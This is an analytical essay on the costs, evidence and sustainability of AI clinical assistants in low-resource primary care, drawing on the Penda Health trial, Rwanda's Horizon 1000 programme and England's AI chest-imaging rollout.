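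The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Callers who did not know each patient's group phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each reported failure.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher (p = 0.13). The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably partly because the two groups drew patients from a different mix of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other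 group's.

The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect an ambitious fall in the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

The notes improved again. In 2,000 records, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the assistant. But the researchers found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

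Several things may explain why the notes improved without a visible change in patients' health. Treatment failed for about 2% of patients in each group, so many of the corrected errors probably concerned illnesses that would have cleared up anyway. Clinicians also often disregarded the advice. The expert panel judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings to be safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of them. Penda already audited its care closely, which left less to improve. A clinic with weaker care might gain more, if it has the staff to act on the warnings. A newer model might also do better than GPT-4o.

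### What a visit costs

Companies usually charge for language models by the *token*, a short piece of text. In the trial, the model cost an average of $0.04 per patient. AI Consult gave about 7.6 responses per visit in the first study (155,450 responses over 20,589 visits). At that rate, each response would cost roughly half a cent.

If a company charges $2.50 per million tokens that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes, a response that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 150 costs 0.53 cents, 71% of it for reading. In one place, Agweyu and colleagues describe their half-cent figure as based on tokens "used", and in another as based on tokens "generated". If they counted only the text the model wrote, the real charge could be about three times as high.

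At four cents a visit, Penda's 400,000 visits a year would cost $16,000. The table adds the other yearly costs for a network of 16 clinics, first with 400,000 visits a year and then with 80,000.

| Yearly cost for 16 clinics | 25,000 visits per clinic | 5,000 visits per clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | $16,000 | $3,200 |
| Hosting | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Computers and internet (invented) | $14,400 | $14,400 |
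| Coaching and technical support (invented) | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Doctors' review of 2,000 records (invented) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$65,400** | **$52,600** |
| **Cost per visit** | **$0.16** | **$0.66** |

The hosting figure is based on Penda's offer to let outsiders use a test copy of the system for up to $500 a month. A working system for 16 clinics could cost more. The coaching figure covers pay for one clinician and one technician. The review figure is based on ten minutes per record at $15 an hour. The table leaves out the cost of the electronic record system itself.

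It also leaves out clinicians' time, which could be the largest cost. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the assistant and 13.0 without. Over 400,000 visits, the extra 3.4 minutes would total nearly 23,000 hours, the work of about 13 full-time clinical officers. At a hypothetical wage of $5 an hour, the extra time would cost 28 cents a visit, seven times the charge for the model. But in the trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may have mostly disappeared. A ministry can check this cheaply in its own pilot, because the record system can log how long visits take.

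The median insured primary care visit in Rwanda costs about $1, so an extra 16 cents is substantial, and an extra 66 cents would be very hard to justify.

### What cheaper models would change

If the price of the model fell by 90%, the busy network would save $14,400, or 22% of its total cost. The quiet one would save less than 6%. Even a free model would leave costs of 12 cents a visit in the busy clinics and 62 cents in the quiet ones, because maintaining computers and coaching staff would still cost money.

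The saving may not last, either. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, and a network might spend the saving on a stronger model or on more checks per visit. Switching models is technically easy because AI Consult uses written instructions rather than a specially trained model. But Penda spent months adjusting those instructions so that red warnings were neither too rare nor too frequent, and a different model could change how often they appear. Someone would have to check the warning rate again, much as tuberculosis programmes have to reset the threshold when their X-ray software changes.

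Supervision is the only other cost that better models might reduce. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models grade the same notes that doctors graded, and the models agreed with the doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other. The models' grades also showed a larger benefit from AI Consult, perhaps because clinicians had learned to write notes that a language model rates highly. I'd let a model do the first round of checking but keep doctors reading a random sample.

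### What a ministry could promise its treasury

Penda's patients pay in cash or through insurance, so it can recover 16 cents from its fees. A public clinic that treats people for free needs a budget line, and its ministry has to explain what the money would achieve.

Counting only the price of the model, the first study's results imply a cost of about 56 cents for each treatment error avoided. That is very low, but a treasury official choosing between the assistant and more malaria drugs needs to know how many people would be healthier. At the trial's best estimate of the effect and the full costs above, avoiding one treatment failure would cost about $33 in the busy clinics and $131 in the quiet ones. Those prices might be reasonable if the failures were serious, but many may just have been return visits, and the true effect could be zero.

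Savings on medicines are a more promising argument. Antibiotics cost patients in the AI group an average of 15 cents less, with a range of 4 to 25 cents. That is more than the cost of the model and close to the full cost in a busy network. However, the researchers did this analysis after the trial and advise caution. Penda's patients spent almost $4 each on antibiotics, so the saving was only about 4%. If a public clinic spent 50 cents per patient, a hypothetical figure, the same percentage would save it two cents per patient.

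A ministry could honestly promise better records and perhaps slightly cheaper prescribing, but not yet healthier patients. A sensible funding request might cover two years in busy clinics that already have electronic records and include money to measure health outcomes.

### Horizon 1000 and Rwanda's AI scaling hub

The largest test of these tools in public clinics is due to begin in Rwanda. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a programme to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes a joint commitment of $50 million in "funding, technology, and technical support". The tools are meant to help health workers follow complex guidelines and spend less time on paperwork. The announcement does not name the software, so Penda's results may not apply.

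Rwanda planned to start with more than 50 clinics, according to the Associated Press's *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics*. Andrew Muhire, a senior health ministry official, told the agency that the technology should strengthen clinical judgment rather than replace it. In July, allAfrica's *Bill Gates in Rwanda to Explore Health, AI Progress* (2026) still described the programme as a pilot. In September, the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said it would soon include other African countries. None of these accounts gives the number of clinics using the tools, so it is unclear how much the partners had deployed by late 2026.

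Many clinics may not be ready for an assistant like Penda's, which depends on clinicians typing their notes during the visit. The Global Fund's *Rwanda Digital Health Case Study* estimates that Rwanda's national electronic record system has reached 60% of health facilities.

The AI scaling hub is a separate, smaller project. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's minister for information technology, signed the agreement with the Gates Foundation in April 2025. The foundation pledged up to $7.5 million over three years, according to allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026). The foundation's grant record, *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025), lists $7,374,838 for that centre in Kigali over 34 months from November 2025. The grant covers maternal health, farming and education, so only part of the money is for health. Ingabire clearly has authority, but the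 yearly costs of a clinic tool would normally belong in the health ministry's budget.

OpenAI's announcement does not cover who will pay for Horizon 1000 after 2028. The later press reports give no handover date, Rwandan share of the costs or budget line, and the hub's grant record includes no plan for costs after the grant. The partners may have a private agreement. If they don't, they have little time to make one. The hub's grant ends around September 2028 and Rwanda's financial year starts in July, so the health ministry would need to prepare its budget request in 2027 or early 2028.

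The total looks generous at $50,000 per clinic. The estimate above implies running costs of about $3,300 to $4,100 per clinic a year, or up to $4.1 million for all 1,000, though clinics without computers or reliable power would cost more. But the announcement does not separate cash from technology. If much of OpenAI's share is free use of its models, the clinics will not see a bill for that use during the pilot. The ministry could ask for a monthly statement of what it would have cost at the normal price.

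Rwanda could also make sure that it can change supplier, having seen Babyl close when its British parent failed. Penda's design would help, because another model can replace GPT-4o and the full instructions are public. However, the record software belongs to a company, and commercial use requires a separate deal. Sands of the Global Fund, writing about AI in general, argues that countries should choose and finance AI tools in line with their own data systems and purchasing rules. Those rules would give Rwanda a reason to settle such terms before the free period ends.

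### The Gates Foundation's billion-dollar pledge

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation promised at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools. About 40% is for health, 40% for education, and the rest for farming and digital foundations such as data in neglected languages, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). The health share also has to cover research on new drugs and vaccines, so clinic assistants will get only part of it.

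Suzman said that AI efficiencies cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health, according to *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026). The pledge provides about $200 million a year for health worldwide, less than the average of $320 million a year that the US had planned to give Kenya alone under the agreement that a court later struck down. An assistant also can't replace a missing nurse or supply medicine that is out of stock, and a red warning that recommends a test doesn't help the patient if the clinic has run out of that test.

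Bill Gates has acknowledged a "potential bias" because he still has financial ties to the technology industry, according to *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, 2026). To its credit, the foundation paid for the trial that found no significant benefit. But it launched Horizon 1000 before that trial was published, much as India expanded Kilkari before the large trial of Kilkari's health effects.

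Some of the new money could pay for a trial big enough to settle whether patients benefit. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided against extending their trial because of the cost and logistics. If Horizon 1000 reaches even a few dozen busy clinics, those clinics should see that many patients quickly. The program could introduce the tools to clinics in random order and compare those that have them with those still waiting.

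## What reviews of many projects say about leadership and budget

Babyl, Kilkari and MomConnect are well documented partly because they were unusually large, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary pilot survives. Reviews that pool many projects should be a better guide. Several conclude that government commitment and steady funding help projects last, but the evidence for this is thin, and some of the reviews rely on one another.

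### Twelve studies from 17,273 records

Kaboré, Ngangue and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers and facilitators for the sustainability of digital health interventions*, searched three databases for research on what helps digital health projects last in low- and middle-income countries. They found 17,273 records, read 19 articles in full and kept 12.

According to the review's abstract, the helpful factors centre on strong commitment from government and other partners. The results section gives a different impression. This table counts how many of the 12 studies the researchers cite for each factor:

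| Factor | Effect on lasting use | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Better quality of care | Helps | 9 |
| Ease of use | Helps | 6 |
| Problems using the system | Hinders | 4 |
| Limited resources | Hinders | 4 |
| Poor or expensive internet access | Hinders | 3 |
| Unreliable electricity | Hinders | 2 |
| Support from government and other institutions | Helps | 1 |
| Available funding | Helps | 1 |

The single study behind the finding on government support appears to be a set of interviews with 19 policymakers in Ghana. They may well be right, but policymakers have an obvious reason to think that policymakers matter. (One other study mentions giving digital health priority at national level.)

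Far more studies mention that the system improved care, which fits the simpler explanation that useful tools last. But the factors mentioned most often aren't necessarily the most important. A nurse can easily tell a researcher that an app is slow, for example, but may not know who pays for the server.

The choice of studies also limits what the review can show. Kaboré and colleagues excluded case studies, which are often the only publications that follow a project through its handover. Their geographic search terms covered only sub-Saharan Africa and poverty in general, and 11 of the 12 studies come from Africa. Their table of studies doesn't show whether each system was still running after its grant ended. They acknowledge that 12 studies are too few to draw adequate conclusions.

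The table lists none of the 12 as an AI project. They include a system for reporting the side effects of medicines, several phone apps, and Zoom sessions at a rehabilitation centre in Jordan. One study covers "health technologies" in general, so its six interviewees may have mentioned AI, but the review's search terms did not include it. The review is therefore evidence about older digital tools, and applying it to AI means assuming that its findings also hold there.

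### How independent are the reviews?

The 2018 best-practice paper by Labrique and colleagues bases its advice on practitioners' experience, using case studies discussed at a meeting in Ghana. The advice covers the programme itself, the people using it, the technology, health policy and funding, and wider infrastructure. The writers included staff of the Ghana Health Service, which runs the telemedicine service that the paper praises, and of Dimagi, which makes CommCare, another project the paper presents as a success. These writers would know details that outsiders might not. They report that their experts were willing to discuss failures, but they present nearly all the projects they name as successes.

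Two of the other successes look weaker in hindsight. The paper credits Mobile Kunji's rapid growth to its simplicity, but India's health ministry left it out of the national programme because of the cost of cards, training and calls. The paper also describes MomConnect as part of South Africa's health department since 2015, but donors were still paying for much of the service then.

Kaboré and colleagues repeatedly cite this paper as agreeing with their findings, but the two works overlap in places. Both list the advice that projects should be "triggered and selected according to the needs of the health system", which the 2018 paper took from the non-profit PATH. *The scale-up and sustainability of digital health interventions*, an editorial by Ebenso, Namisango and colleagues (2025), then summarised Kaboré's review and named strong government commitment as a key factor. A reader who sees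 this claim in all three publications could easily mistake it for three separate findings, when much of the support comes from one set of interviews and one meeting, both in Ghana.

### What the reviews of AI projects add

*Deploying medical AI in low-resource settings* (Al-Ganad, Al-Shahdhi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 papers on medical AI. Twenty mention dependence on pilots or donors, 19 a weak link to national digital health plans, and 17 a lack of plans for maintenance and upgrades. More papers mention problems with data and local skills (36) and with infrastructure (34).

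These counts need a lot of caution. At least five papers seem to appear twice in the list, with the same author and journal and almost the same title, but different years. One by Ross in *BMJ Open*, for example, is dated both 2015 and 2025. The list also includes general overviews of medical AI, which can't show how a particular project in a poor country ended. The article has only 13 references, so readers can't trace most of the 44 papers. Even without the duplicates and overviews, "20 of 44" would mean only that 20 papers mention donor dependence, not that 20 projects closed when a donor left.

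Nate Miller describes a survey of 28 non-profits that run community health worker programmes in 18 countries. Of these, 61% were piloting AI tools, but only one organisation reported meaningful integration into a national health system. Governments had approved or jointly led most of the AI projects but were the sole owner of none. Miller's own mapping of 38 programmes found that 68% were active pilots. These figures help show who is in charge at the start, but they can't yet show which projects will last, because most are still pilots.

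Researchers have also interviewed people involved in six AI health pilots in the UK Foreign Office's Frontier Technologies programme. Projects that already had contacts among health officials and clinicians did better at developing and scaling their tools. This is more convincing than praise for a sponsor after a success, because the contacts existed before the results. But six projects is a tiny sample, and well-connected teams may also be more experienced. Drawing on its health chatbot pilots, the Frontier Technologies Hub (2025) similarly stresses the need for a "whole systems approach" that covers the health service around a tool as well as the software.

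Joseph presents no new data but argues for a plan to scale AI that covers policy, infrastructure, financing, staff and trust. The article's most interesting claim is that projects started and paid for by governments will fit local needs better than projects chosen by donors. This is plausible and testable. The citations are a recurring problem, and not only for the claim about tuberculosis pilots in East Africa. To support the statement that servers go offline and trained staff move on when funding ends, Joseph cites a study of AI literacy in Saudi Arabia, a rich country whose hospitals don't depend on donor grants.

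### Samoa's stop-smoking service

TXTTaofiTapaa ("text stop smoke"), a text-message service that does not use AI, helps people in Samoa give up smoking. New Zealand paid to adapt it from one of its own programmes. *Assessing the Cross-Cultural Adaptation and Translation of a Text-Based Mobile Smoking Cessation* (McCool, Tanielu and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team held focus groups with smokers and ex-smokers, sent participants messages for a week and then asked what they thought.

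*Factors influencing the sustainability of digital health interventions in low-resource settings* (McCool, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) describes a digital service in Samoa to help people quit tobacco. The service fitted the country's strategy for preventing chronic disease, and the health ministry had a licence to use it and was responsible for running it. In a small trial without random assignment, more people quit than before. Yet two years later the service was still unused. It had no secure place in the tobacco-control budget, and accountability for launching it was weak.

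The missing budget may have been a symptom of other problems. McCool and colleagues mention a major reorganisation just as the service was due to start, weariness with short projects funded by outsiders, and too little money for hidden costs. Their evaluation also missed much of the work done by people the project didn't pay, so the ministry may not have known what a full year of the service would require. If the reorganisation left nobody free to write a budget request, more money for tobacco control might not have helped.

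India had a similar text-message service, which was still running when McCool and colleagues wrote. Two government ministries backed it, and 180,000 people registered in the first month, though some of them had never smoked. The comparison can't separate the effect of having a sponsor from the effect of having money, because India's service had both and Samoa's was short of both.

### Why these studies may overstate leadership

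The people who worked on the Samoan service thought at first that it had good support from local organisations. After it went unused, they concluded that local partners had lacked "skin in the game". The second judgment may be correct, but they made it knowing the outcome. If the service had launched, they could easily have cited the same signed licence and cooperative officials as evidence of strong leadership.

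Researchers also find surviving projects more easily than those that have closed. A running service has staff to interview, a website and often a press officer, while a closed one may have left only a final report to its donor. The South African study of MomConnect and other national tools included no failed projects for comparison, and the 2018 best-practice paper names hardly any.

Usefulness creates a subtler error, because a good tool attracts both sponsors and money. In an invented set of 200 projects, 100 are useful. Sponsors back 80 of the useful projects and 20 of the others. Half of the useful projects and a tenth of the others survive, whether or not they have a sponsor. Overall, 42 of the 100 projects with a sponsor survive, compared with 18 of the 100 without one. A researcher who didn't measure usefulness would conclude that a sponsor more than doubles the chance of survival.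 Comparing useful projects only with each other removes this apparent effect.

Ebenso and colleagues note that most reports from poorer countries describe pilots lasting 12 to 24 months. Researchers whose funding ends with the pilot can ask people whether they expect the system to last, but can't stay to see whether it does. This may be why so much of the literature on lasting use consists of opinions about what would help.

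### England: money without a single buyer

If lack of money is the main thing holding projects back, projects that already have funding should move quickly. A programme in England partly tests this. In 2023, the National Health Service (NHS) there put £21 million into AI that helps read chest X-rays and CT scans, partly to find lung cancer sooner. The money went to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals.

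*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) is based on 51 interviews, 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents.

| Step | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites |
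| Trusts using the AI | 66 | 24 by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

A year and a half after the planned start, about a third of the trusts still weren't using the software.

Much of the delay came from divided authority. A network could choose a product for all its trusts but had no power to sign a contract for them. In some networks, one trust led the contracting and the rest agreed to adopt its contract, while in other networks every trust arranged its own. Each trust also had its own safety and data-protection approvals, often with its own forms, and many would not or could not process another trust's paperwork. Engineers often had to connect the software to each hospital's imaging system separately.

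Competitive bidding also took time. Sixteen companies bid, each network received between four and nine offers, and only two companies won contracts in the ten networks that took part in the research. All ten then received queries from losing bidders, including some legal challenges. The busy staff whom the software was meant to relieve also had to choose, install and learn it. Interviewees said that a dedicated project manager helped considerably, and six networks mentioned the value of a clinical champion.

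The programme had money and the support of its national leaders, but it had no sponsor who could give approval on behalf of everyone involved. In a country where one ministry runs most hospitals, the same software might be installed faster and with less money per hospital, although England's separate approvals also give staff a chance to catch safety problems.

Because of the delays, Ramsay and colleagues couldn't study daily use, costs or effects on patients, so their research can't show how useful the software was. Staff had to finish their own reading of a scan before looking at the AI's, which probably limited the time the software could save. It could still help by moving urgent scans up the queue.

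The study also illustrates how research can miss the projects that are struggling most. Two of the 12 networks did not take part. One had joined late, and the other was having so much difficulty with the AI that it had no capacity to work with researchers.

### What happened when England's central money ran out?

Research does not yet give a good answer about costs or lasting use. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, left both to a second phase of the research. The plan for that phase, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, covers costs, effects, and the experiences of patients and staff. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues also reviewed 114 articles on AI in radiology from around the world and found gaps in the evidence on both costs and lasting use, so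 the lack of follow-up is not limited to poor countries.

Meanwhile, the government announced a further £20 million in central funding in June 2026 to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every NHS trust in England by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). The article also reports that the technology had already helped staff assess more than four million patients. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* calls it "proven technology".

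It is unclear whether the new money also renews the licences at the first 66 trusts. The first round came to about £318,000 per trust. At that price, reaching the other 58 acute trusts would cost £18.5 million and leave £1.5 million for everything else. Prices may have fallen, but many of the first trusts might have to pay the yearly fee themselves. A trust that keeps paying from its own budget would be much better evidence of survival than one whose central grant continues.

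A different English programme did lose its central funding. In May 2024 the government promised £15.5 million over three years for AI that outlines tumours and healthy organs on scans before radiotherapy, a slow job for doctors. Fifty-one trusts were installing it, and some were already using it, when NHS England cancelled the funding in February 2025 because of limited money, according to The Guardian's *‘Ridiculous’ cuts to AI cancer tech funding in England could cost lives*. The cancellation shows that a public budget in a rich country can disappear about as abruptly as a foreign grant, though it is little evidence of whether the tool was any good. It is unknown how many of the 51 trusts carried on at their own expense.

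Money was one of several difficulties in English AI projects. *A system-level analysis of challenges and strategies for scaling artificial intelligence*, an interview study of the NHS AI Lab, identified 15 obstacles to moving beyond pilots and found that they rarely acted alone. This makes it hard to tell from interviews which mattered most.

### A study that could separate leadership, money and usefulness

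A better study would start with a full list of projects before anyone knew how they would end. Donors could supply the list from their grant records, including the projects they would rather forget. The researchers would then take measurements on a fixed date, perhaps six months before each grant ended:

- **Leadership:** a named owner, a signed order to use the system, and staff posts. The score has to leave out budget lines and payments. They are good signs of commitment, but including them would mix leadership with money.
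- **Money:** the share of next year's running costs that a lasting payer has approved, and later the share it has actually released.
- **Usefulness:** how many of the intended staff use the system each week while the grant still pays for everything, along with any evidence that it improves care.

The people scoring the documents shouldn't know what happened to the project later. One year and three years after the grant, the researchers would check the system's logs for routine use and record whether a government or another donor was paying.

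Separating the effect of money from the effect of a sponsor would take many projects, because projects with one usually have the other. Suppose half of the projects with both survive, compared with a quarter of those with a sponsor but no money. A study would need nearly 60 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If only one project in ten has a sponsor but no money, the researchers would have to follow nearly 600 projects.

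An experiment could be much smaller. A donor could take 120 projects that have a sponsor and steady use but no secure funding, and choose 60 at random to receive two more years of running costs. Any large difference between the groups would be due to the money. The donor should also keep checking after the two years, in case the grant only delayed the projects' end. Wellcome's *EVAH* describes a new initiative to support locally led evaluations of AI health tools in low- and middle-income countries, which might suit such a trial.

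Officials sometimes leave for reasons unrelated to a project, such as an election or a routine transfer. Since researchers can't assign ministers at random, they could use these departures to compare projects that lost their sponsor before the budget was final with similar projects that lost theirs afterward. If sponsors matter mainly because they get a project into the budget, losing one before it is final should do far more damage.

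Researchers could begin some of this work with existing records. The US aid cuts of 2025 hit good and bad projects alike, so researchers could compare systems that lost American money with similar ones that had other donors. They could use usage logs from before the cuts to judge which tools staff valued. England's 51 radiotherapy trusts would be even easier to study, since each trust's accounts should show whether it kept paying for the software.
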